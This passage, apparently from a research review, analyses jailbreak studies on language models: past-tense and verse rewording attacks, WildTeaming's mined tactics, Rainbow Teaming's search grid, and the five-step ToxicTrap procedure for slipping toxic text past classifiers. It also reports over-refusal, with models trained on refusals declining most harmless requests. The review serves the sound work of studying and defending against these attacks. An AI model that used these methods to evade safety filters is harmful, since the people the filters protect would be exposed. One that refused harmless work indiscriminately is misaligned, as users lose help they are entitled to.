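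The paper gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% has no direct comparison. It also calls the poems the "top 20" without explaining how the group chose them. If the group discarded poems that had failed in earlier trials, the 62% would overstate how often a new poem would succeed.

The larger experiment does have a baseline. Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 convert them into verse, with five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The prose versions drew unsafe answers 8% of the time and the verse versions 43%, again with one attempt each. These are some of the results:

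| Model | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 prompts in prose | The same prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
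| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The effect of verse depended heavily on the model, although the paper's title calls the method universal. Verse raised the success rate by 62 percentage points on DeepSeek's models, 7 points on OpenAI's and 3 points on Anthropic's, but slightly lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate rose about fivefold overall, and only Qwen3 Max fits the abstract's claim of success rates "up to 18 times higher" than in prose.

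Some models did far worse on the hand-written poems than on the converted prompts. This may be because people write better attack poems than DeepSeek-R1 does, but the two sets also contain different requests. The poems cover a few grave dangers, whereas the 1,200 prompts also cover topics such as defamation and specialized advice.

Bisconti and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-5 model gave the fewest unsafe replies to the poems, and they suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem. A reply that treats the poem as literature and misses the request counts as safe, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model recognized the danger. The evidence that size matters is weak, though, because the three GPT-5 models differed by only two poems out of twenty, and the smaller of OpenAI's open models did worse.

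### Why style might matter

One hypothesis explains both results. A language model is first trained on an enormous range of text, including history books and poetry. Its refusal training uses far fewer examples, and if most of these are direct requests in plain prose, the model may understand an unusually worded request well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it. Researchers call this mismatched generalization. A follow-up by the poetry group, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), proposes that verse is abundant in the initial training text but underrepresented in safety training.

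Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which safety training in English carried over to other languages, and they find it odd that it does not also carry over to the past tense. They guess that a model represents the same idea in much the same way in every language but has to represent the past and present differently. They did not examine any model's internals to test this.

Neither group could check the part of the hypothesis about training data, because the companies don't publish their refusal examples. The differences Bisconti and colleagues found between models are compatible with it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on more varied requests, but they may also have used different training methods or additional filters.

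### Chance, lenient judges and changed requests

Repeated attempts can't account for most of the past-tense results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion apparently sent each direct request only once, and GPT-4o answered 1% of them. Even if every request had a 1% chance on each attempt, twenty attempts would raise the success rate to only 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. R2D2, however, answered 23% of direct requests. At that rate, twenty attempts would give a 99% success rate, so its 98% success rate in the past tense may have nothing to do with tense. The poetry study doesn't have this problem, because each model had one attempt at each prompt.

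Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, separated the effects of wording from those of chance more carefully. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They minimized the randomness in the models' choice of words. When they sent the original wording to two of the models five times, no request that had drawn a safe answer later drew a harmful one. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe answer in the original form but a harmful one in at least one other form. The result hardly changed when they left out rewordings that a judge thought had altered the request.

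Zhou and colleagues found no form of rewording that was more dangerous across all the models. In 20 comparisons with the original wording, they found one significant increase in harmful answers, for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. The models also refused 6% to 18% of harmless requests only after rewording. So ordinary rewording seems to shift a model's decisions in both directions, whereas the past tense and verse make most models more likely to answer. On GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues' indirect questions succeeded 6% of the time, against 57% for one past-tense question. Part of that gap may come from their stricter measure, which required useful harmful content within a short response.

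The past-tense effect is smaller under a stricter judge but doesn't disappear. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the success rate fell from 88% to 65% on GPT-4o and from 53% to 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 1% or less for direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no systematic check against human labels, and their remarks about the o1 models suggest that even the stricter judge may have counted some answers of little use as successes.

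In the poetry study, three language models voted on each answer, and all three were also among the models under attack. Their instructions counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, which could include an answer with no usable details. This broad definition affects verse more than prose, because most prose requests end in a refusal, which any judge can recognize, while a long discussion of a poem gives judges many more chances to wrongly label the answer unsafe. Five people checked 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the judges but give no figure. They call their success rates a probable lower bound, although they note that language models used as judges tend to label too many answers unsafe.

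The most difficult objection is that the rewording may have changed the request. A question about how people used to make pancakes can be a disguised request for a recipe or a real question about history. Under Davis and colleagues' rule, an attack succeeds if the answer provides what the original request asked for. The judges in the past-tense study had the original request, so they shouldn't have counted a general account of the period as a success. If the answer contained full instructions, the attack had succeeded, even if the question sounded historical.

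A historian, a student and an attacker might all send the same question, and an answer about causes and consequences would serve the first two. The model may therefore have erred by giving too much detail rather than by answering at all.

Rewriting a request in verse can also change what is being requested. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each converted prompt stayed in the same category of harm, but two quite different requests can share a category. In a later study by the same group, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) also used DeepSeek-R1 to turn AILuminate prompts into verse, and they published the instruction they gave it. The instruction required every poem to include a request for practical guidance, so an original prompt that asked for less would have become a more harmful request.

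Sorokoletova and colleagues also made a comparison that leaves less room for this, testing Qwen3 14B on 20 pairs of verse and prose prompts and labelling the answers by hand. Seven of the verse prompts and six of the prose prompts drew unsafe answers. On the automatically converted prompts, the same model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 47%. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a large effect of verse, but the results suggest that something besides style contributed to that increase.

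To find out which features of verse matter, Sorokoletova and colleagues removed poetic devices from poems and added them to prose, using 30 pairs. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to prose made 7 of 30 refused requests succeed, but in all seven the researchers had replaced openly harmful words with milder synonyms to fit the rhyme. Putting the harmful words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the outcomes consistently, which no single poetic device did. This suggests that verse works partly because poets avoid plain terms, which is consistent with the past-tense attack's weakness in categories full of telltale words.

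They also looked at the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each new word draws on each earlier one. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it could predict whether the answer would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy. The model's attention evidently reflects whether the prompt is a poem, but it reflects much less of whatever determines whether the model answers or refuses.

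### Models from 2026

Attack papers report that past-tense rewording still works on many recent systems. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 57% on eleven chat models, with 45% on GPT-5. Their judge also counted information that someone could plausibly misuse, so the successful answers may not have contained working instructions. In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) obtained harmful pictures from current image generators.

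The best evidence on newer chat models comes from another study by the poetry group. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate prompts in five literary or scholarly styles and sent them to 31 models. Direct requests succeeded about 4% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9% of the rewritten prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 to 16%, GPT-5.4 to 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73%. The companies rank in much the same order as they did for verse in 2025.

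These figures don't isolate the effect of style, because each rewritten prompt also asks the model to interpret something, which may distract it from the harmful request. The five styles also don't include plain verse. The judges were given only the answer, without the request, and were told to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. Even so, the results suggest that a model that resists one style won't necessarily resist others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had given unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the converted poems but gave them to 26% of these prompts, and the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 9% to 56%.

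### Training a model to refuse one kind of rewording

R2D2, the model most vulnerable to the past tense, had already gone through adversarial training against nonsensical strings added to requests. That training gave it no protection against grammatical questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore tested whether training on past-tense examples would help.

They split the 100 requests in half, made 394 past-tense questions from one half, and kept the other half for testing. They paired each question with a short refusal and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pairs. They also added ordinary conversations to the training data and varied their number, so the share of refusals works much like α in the formula for refusal training. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

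| Refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense attack success, 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack failed on every test request, so the training carried over to new requests in the same tense. But the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. A larger share of refusals gave no further protection and caused much more over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prefer the 2% mix as a compromise and expect that more data would improve the balance further. The model trained on that mix refused 6% of the harmless requests, while Llama 3 8B, run with an additional safety instruction, refused 19% and had a similar attack success rate of 27%.

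A little fine-tuning can close the gap, which fits the idea that past-tense examples were missing from the original training. The model may have learned to recognize harmful requests in the past tense, or to refuse any question about the past on a sensitive subject. Harmless history questions would distinguish the two, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report a separate test on them. They also don't report whether the fine-tuned models did better against the future tense or any other rewording. A broader approach, used with WildJailbreak, is to train on many kinds of rewording together with harmless counterparts.

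*Adversarial Paraphrasing Red-Teaming for LLaMA, Mistral & Pythia* (Luebbers, 2025), a small project written up for a course on AI safety, compared two ways of training on paraphrases. It used 64 harmful prompts, each in its original form and in three rewordings that changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or the way of expressing the meaning. The three models, with seven to eight billion parameters, were base versions without safety training, so their low initial refusal rate does not show whether paraphrasing can defeat safety training.

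| Training | Average refusal rate | Average rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 41% |
| Preference training, 580 examples | 17% | 22% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 580 examples | 89% | 8% |

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given refusal word by word. Luebbers used direct preference optimization, a form of preference training in which each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A model can achieve this without refusing often. If the probability of a refusal rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand while that of the rejected response stays the same, the ratio improves a hundredfold, but the model still almost never refuses. This could explain the 17%, though Luebbers did not test it. Preference training also roughly halved the rate of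 harmful answers, so the refusal rate understates its effect.

This is one person's project on three small models, so it can't show which method is better in general. Models that already refuse direct requests might respond differently to preference training. Luebbers's published summary lists only harmful test prompts and gives no refusal rate for harmless ones. It describes the supervised training data as 580 prompts paired with refusals and mentions no ordinary conversations. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, a mix with 30% refusals was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse most harmless requests on related topics, so the 89% may include many indiscriminate refusals.

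## WildJailbreak: a large training set of rewritten requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model against one kind of rewording, but people who attack chatbots use thousands. WildJailbreak is a public set of about 262,000 prompts and responses meant to cover a wide range of them. Jiang and colleagues (2024) built it and trained models on it, as they describe in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The companies with the most robust models kept their safety data private, and the existing public sets contained few disguised requests. The hope is that a model trained on enough different disguises will learn to recognize a harmful request however it is disguised.

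### Tactics from chat logs

The method, WildTeaming, starts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between chatbots and people who had not been asked to attack them. Jiang and colleagues took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged and sent the prompts to Tulu 2 7B, a model with light safety training. They kept the prompts whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful, which left about 16,850.

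They read about 200 of these by hand and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then extracted the plain request from every prompt and listed the tactics added to it, writing definitions for any that were new. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, or about six per prompt. Jiang and colleagues grouped similar definitions, which left 5,688 distinct tactics. Some were new to the research literature, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as humour.

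### Rewriting and filtering

The rewritten harmful requests in WildJailbreak come from the following procedure.

1. Take one of 50,050 plain harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote to cover 13 categories of risk.
2. Draw between two and seven tactics at random from the 500 most common groups.
3. Have GPT-4 or another language model, Mixtral 8×7B, rewrite the request using those tactics.
4. Discard the rewrite if one classifier finds it off-topic or another finds it harmless.
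5. Pair what remains with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain request.

Unlike Redwood's filter, WildTeaming's filters counter semantic drift by checking that each rewrite still contains the harmful request. But they don't use a target model, so the set may contain many rewrites that the model being trained would have refused anyway.

A rewrite can still drift from the original request's meaning. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples of the method, a request for a program that corrupts a hard drive became a request for one that briefly disrupts the computer without damaging it. In the training set, a rewrite like this would be paired with the refusal written for the original.

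Jiang and colleagues also tested WildTeaming as an attack. They compared it with AutoDAN and with PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's answers. To measure variety, they gave each method 30 attempts per request and calculated

score = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) / 5

where S₃, for example, is the share of requests for which the method found at least three successful prompts that differed enough in meaning. A method that always finds one such prompt and never a second scores 20%. AutoDAN scored between 19% and 20% on all four open models. PAIR scored 60% to 65%, and WildTeaming 87% to 89%. On GPT-4, PAIR and WildTeaming were about equally likely to find one successful prompt, but WildTeaming scored 60% for variety and PAIR 45%.

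### Harmless counterparts

Half of WildJailbreak consists of harmless requests. GPT-4 wrote the plain ones, such as a question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi, to use words found in harmful requests or to touch on sensitive subjects. The rewritten ones went through the same kind of rewriting as the harmful requests, but the filter kept only those it classified as harmless. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

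The table shows the four kinds, using the earlier example of a developer who wants a model never to give out pancake recipes.

| Kind | Number in WildJailbreak | Pancake version | Response in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | "Tell me how to make pancakes." | Refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | "How do I clean a pancake pan?" | Answer |
| Rewritten harmful | 82,728 | A story in which a grandmother teaches a child her pancake recipe | Refusal |
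| Rewritten harmless | 78,706 | A story in which a grandmother teaches a child to clean the pan | Answer |

Without the last row, every grandmother story in the safety data would be paired with a refusal. The model could then get all of them right by refusing whenever a grandmother appeared, whether or not the story included a request for a recipe.

This is the kind of data artifact that *UNMASK* defines. Without the rewritten harmless requests, 100% of rewritten prompts would be paired with refusals, compared with 73% of all prompts in the set. Including them makes the share 51% in both groups, so elaborate wording in general no longer indicates whether to refuse. Particular phrases may still do so, because the filters remove different rewrites from the harmful and harmless halves.

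### What each kind of data contributed

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples without refusals and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each of its four kinds. They then trained other copies with some of the kinds left out.

They tested the models on plain requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and on 2,000 rewritten versions of HarmBench requests. A third test combined HarmBench requests with "Do Anything Now" templates, jailbreak texts that people had written and shared. HarmBench's own classifier, which compares the response with the original request, judged all three. For over-refusal, GPT-4 checked the responses to rewritten harmless requests. (The paper gives their number as both 250 and 210, but the reported percentages fit only 250.)

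| Safety data in training | Plain harmful: attack success | Rewritten harmful: attack success | Do Anything Now: attack success | Rewritten harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, plain and rewritten | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
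| Rewritten only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Rewritten harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

The model trained on harmful requests alone had the lowest attack success on rewritten requests, but it also refused more than half of the harmless rewritten requests. This problem barely showed up on XSTest, a set of plain, harmless questions that sound alarming. The same model refused 10.0% of them, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds of request.

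Training only on direct requests did little to protect the model against rewritten ones, which still succeeded 57.5% of the time.

General ability changed little. When the training data included all four kinds of request, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, went from 49.5 to 49.7, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, went from 5.84 to 6.29. Scores on arithmetic and reasoning fell by two or three points.

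The first few thousand examples produced most of the drop in attack success. In a smaller experiment with 150,000 ordinary examples, adding 2,000 from WildJailbreak cut attack success on the rewritten requests from 72.5% to 9.5%, and adding 60,000 cut it to 2.3%. The larger amount also reduced refusals of rewritten harmless requests from 8.8% to 3.2%. More data therefore reduced both kinds of error, whereas raising the share of refusals in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's mix had mainly increased over-refusal.

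### Harm or style

The 1.7% in the main experiment measures how well the model handles new requests rewritten with familiar tactics. The test requests don't overlap with the training requests, but their rewrites use tactics from the same 500 groups and went through the same filters. Jiang and colleagues made the test harder by replacing some common openings with synonyms and keeping only prompts that had succeeded against at least one of several weaker models, but these changes didn't introduce new tactics.

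The Do Anything Now templates are a better test because they come from another source. The attack success rate on them was 14.0%, eight times as high. Even these templates may be partly familiar, since users could have pasted similar ones into the chat logs that supplied the tactics.

Harmless examples seem to have helped against these templates. The model trained on all four kinds did much better than the one trained only on harmful requests, at 14.0% against 36.7%. Among the models trained only on rewritten requests, the rates were 16.0% with harmless examples and 44.3% without. The models without harmless examples apparently had less safety data overall, but that can't fully explain the difference, because in the smaller experiment 20,000 examples spread over all four kinds brought the rate down to 23.0%. Harmless examples probably help because a model can't treat elaborate wording as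 a sign of harm when harmless prompts have it too, so it has to learn more about the request itself. These results are the study's best evidence that the set teaches something beyond its own style, and they are more about the effect of the harmless examples than the number of tactics.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on Do Anything Now data alone. Attack success on those templates fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but on WildJailbreak's rewritten requests it only fell from 71.0% to 68.3%. This suggests that the variety of tactics in the training data matters, but no experiment varied the number of tactics alone. The two datasets also differ in size and in whether they include harmless examples.

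After training on rewritten requests only, the model still answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests. If it had learned to recognize harm in any form, it should have had no trouble with requests that weren't hidden inside an elaborate story. Its refusals evidently still depended on the form of the prompt, which is why the full set needs plain examples as well. Redwood's concern that a classifier may learn the signs of an attack applies here too.

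### Later models and training sets

The most prominent use of WildJailbreak is in Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the supervised training data contained about 939,000 prompts, including 50,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and about 11,000 from CoCoNot. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* describes WildGuardMix as derived from WildJailbreak. CoCoNot includes harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline.

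When the developers removed all three sets, the 8-billion-parameter model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from WildJailbreak. With the sets included, the average still fell later in training, from 93.1 to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, although the prompts available for preference training included some from WildJailbreak. A developer who tests only after the supervised stage would therefore overestimate the safety of the finished model.

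The Tülu developers removed the 0.7% of WildJailbreak that overlapped with their safety tests. They looked for shared runs of eight words because they found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. A training prompt could therefore still use the same tactics as a test prompt if the wording differed.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains a model to draft an answer and then check it for safety, added rewrites from PAIR and two other attack methods to the full set of 262,000 examples. For each method, the researchers rewrote 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, so the new data kept the balance of the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses WildJailbreak's harmless rewrites to measure over-refusal in models trained on other data.

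### Rainbow Teaming's grid

WildTeaming takes its tactics from users. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months earlier, starts with a fixed list of tactics and searches for prompts that work against a particular model. It uses a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

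In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer in the cell.

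Changing the risk category changes the request, so this is not a search for paraphrases. For example, a grandmother story about pancakes might become a fake inspection form about waffles. The advantage is that a trick found in one cell can be reused in others. The similarity check keeps the trick from being copied unchanged. Without the check, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike.

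After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. The method did less well at eliciting specific content. Of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but only 7 according to JailbreakBench's classifier, even with four responses to each prompt.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the method to make training data. They filled 15 grids with prompts targeting Llama 2 7B, 1,500 in total, and had a larger Llama 2 model write refusals for 1,200 of them. They fine-tuned the 7B model on these refusals and tested it on the other 300 prompts.

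| Test of Llama 2 7B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts (GPT-4 as judge) | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench requests (Llama Guard as judge) | 14% | 0% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search (GPT-4 as judge) | 92% | 39% |

The held-out prompts came from the same method, grid and target as the training prompts, so the 0.3% figure again applies only to familiar attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues reran the search on the fine-tuned model, it found prompts that worked in 39% of cells. Training had made the model considerably more robust, but the test on held-out prompts greatly exaggerated the improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that repeating the cycle would make the model more robust still, but they left that for later work.

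PAIR had only one success in the comparison before fine-tuning, as judged by JailbreakBench's stricter classifier. The result for PAIR is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning protects against a different method.

Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuning data contained no harmless prompts. Scores for arithmetic, knowledge and helpfulness fell only slightly, but these tests don't include harmless requests in elaborate disguises. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, both models trained on rewritten harmful requests without rewritten harmless ones refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests. Some of Rainbow Teaming's gain may therefore also come from indiscriminate refusals.

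### Fresh attacks on trained models

Jiang and colleagues tested their models only on fixed sets of prompts. They did not let an attacker search for new weaknesses after training, so they have no result comparable to the 39% for Rainbow Teaming.

A study of another form of adversarial training suggests how large the gap could be. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked Mistral 7B through R2D2 training, which keeps updating its attacks as the model changes. These attacks add strings of text to harmful requests, so the comparison with rewording is indirect. After 50 training steps, none of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless question in XSTest and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary prompts. It was close to being what *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls "vacuously safe",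 its term for a system that does nothing.

With more training, the model became useful again and its resistance weakened.

| Training steps | Success of fixed attacks | Success of newly generated attacks | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

At 250 steps, the model looked nearly safe when tested with the fixed attacks, but new attacks of the same type succeeded on two requests in five. The model still refused most of the harmless questions, so even heavy over-refusal doesn't guarantee that an attacker will fail.

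Newer projects distinguish more sharply between old and new attacks. *ReSI* (2026) trains models on WildJailbreak and uses the set's own 2,000 test prompts to test them on familiar material, with separate tests for attacks that adapt to the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) takes only the plain requests from WildJailbreak as starting points for training, has an attacker model rewrite them during training, and uses the set's own rewrites as a test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, also train an attacker to keep discovering new strategies, because they consider unseen attacks more important than known ones.

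WildJailbreak also leaves out attacks that unfold over a conversation, because Jiang and colleagues collected tactics only from single messages. *X-Teaming*, by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, studies attacks that spread a harmful request over several exchanges that each seem harmless. Training on single prompts, however varied, gives a model no examples of these attacks.

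## Safety filters tested with paraphrases and retrained on rewritten text

Training a chat model on rewritten requests does not change the guard model that screens its prompts and outputs, and guard models can be just as sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard that rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe, but rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41% likely. With a cut-off at 50%, the guard would block the second refusal as unsafe.

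### Different scores for the same meaning

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models from the Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They took responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection for studying hate speech, and used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to reword each one and then discard rewordings it classified as changing the meaning. They measured inconsistency by the label flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase moves the guard's score across 50%.

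Fewer than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard. Flips in the unsafe group are the ones useful to an attacker, because they let harmful text through. These percentages are rough. Several are round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the unsafe group was small. Responses with more paraphrases also have more chances to flip.

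The check on meaning was also weak. When Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, 36% of the pairs it accepted fell short of the required rating. A stricter setting cut this to 8% but rejected more than 90% of the good paraphrases. Some of the flips may therefore come from changes in meaning, in which case the guard was right to change its score. In one printed pair, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorized people in.

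Drift can't explain all of the inconsistency, because it also appeared in a second test that used refusals people had written and checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of these refusals an average safety score above 0.95. But after some prompts, its score for "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed by 0.99 from its score for a standard refusal.

The repair needs no new labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, the method picks a single target score p̂ and trains the guard to minimize

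(|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

Guards trained towards the average score drifted towards calling everything safe, which is consistent but useless. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and check whether they are skewed. If most are low and a few are high, the target is the 25th percentile. If most are high and a few are low, it is the 75th. If they are balanced, it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious. For example, if five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is 0.39 but the target is 0.15, so training mainly lowers the two high scores.

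Averaged over the six guards, the flip rate fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, where people had labelled the responses, rose from 66.3% to 67.9%. The paper's figure of about 2.5% is the relative gain. Because the training never uses correct labels, a guard can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. The smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate fell from 35% to 7%, but its accuracy only rose from 48% to 49%, which is about chance level.

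Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among the confidently unsafe responses fell for all six guards, but flips among the confidently safe ones rose for three, in one case from 19% to 27%. The training may therefore have made those three guards more likely to block harmless text in an unusual style.

### ToxicTrap

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) introduces ToxicTrap, an attack designed to make toxicity classifiers pass toxic text as harmless by changing a few words. It searches for the wording most likely to fool a guard, which the tests above did not do. Unlike ToxSearch, it starts from text that is already toxic and targets the classifier itself. The attack has five steps.

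1. Start from a toxic text that the classifier catches.
2. Replace each word in turn with a placeholder and record how much the classifier's score changes. This ranks the words by importance.
3. Replace the most important word with a near-synonym, or alter its spelling.
4. Discard any version that changes too many words, puts in a different part of speech, or moves too far from the original by a measure of sentence similarity.
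5. Continue down the list until the classifier calls the text harmless or no allowed changes remain.

A multilabel classifier checks text separately for qualities such as insult, threat and obscenity, so an attack succeeds only if it removes every toxic label. The ToxicTrap attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, with an average of 49 queries per text. Using only synonyms, without altered spellings, it succeeded 96% of the time.

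Bespalov and colleagues then added ToxicTrap examples to the training data of three classifiers and ran the attack again on the retrained versions.

| Classifier | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99% | 60% |
| Wikipedia comments, several labels | 99% | 72% |
| Tweets, three classes | 72% | 11% |

These figures come from new searches. The gain was uneven, and the multilabel classifier still failed on nearly three-quarters of the texts.

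To test whether training protects against an unseen attack, Bespalov and colleagues trained the tweet classifier on examples from five other published attacks. ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72% to 6%, lower than after training on ToxicTrap's own examples. The classifier's average recall, the share of each class that it recognized, fell from 71% to 64%. The five attacks also swap in synonyms or alter spellings, so ToxicTrap was a new combination of changes the classifier had already seen. A slower search that keeps several candidate texts at once had succeeded on 90% of tweets before retraining, and it might also have succeeded on more than 6% afterwards.

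Some of the successes are doubtful. In one printed example, ToxicTrap changes a swear word to "lousy" in a complaint about a concert tour. The classifier then rates the tweet as harmless, which seems correct, but the attack counts as a success.

### Toxic examples that are no longer toxic

Some of the same Amazon researchers later measured how common this is (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, *TaeBench*, 2025). They ran 25 attacks, including 20 variants of ToxicTrap, and collected 936,742 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. People checked samples of 200 and found that 88.5% were still toxic and 79.6% read like something a person might write. In one failure, an attack had changed a sentence about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle to one about "capable geeks".

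Harmless paraphrases distort a test that labels them harmful, because it counts the classifier's correct answers as errors. If 11.5% of the examples are harmless, a perfect classifier will let them through, and the measured attack success rate will be 11.5%. In training, the altered text keeps the original's label, so the classifier learns that a remark about capable geeks is toxic. Unnatural wording can also give the classifier a shortcut, as Ziegler suspected had happened with Redwood's injury classifier.

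Zhu and colleagues therefore filtered the examples in four steps, with people checking a new sample after each.

| After this step | Texts left | Toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Check grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Keep text that two models rate toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

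About 89% of the distinct texts passed the grammar check. Judging by the samples, the last step then removed roughly 33,000 harmless texts and 104,000 toxic ones, so it discarded about three useful examples for every one it was right to remove. The loss probably isn't random either, because the toxic texts that both models miss are the best disguised and the most useful for training a classifier. Redwood avoided this problem by having people label everything.

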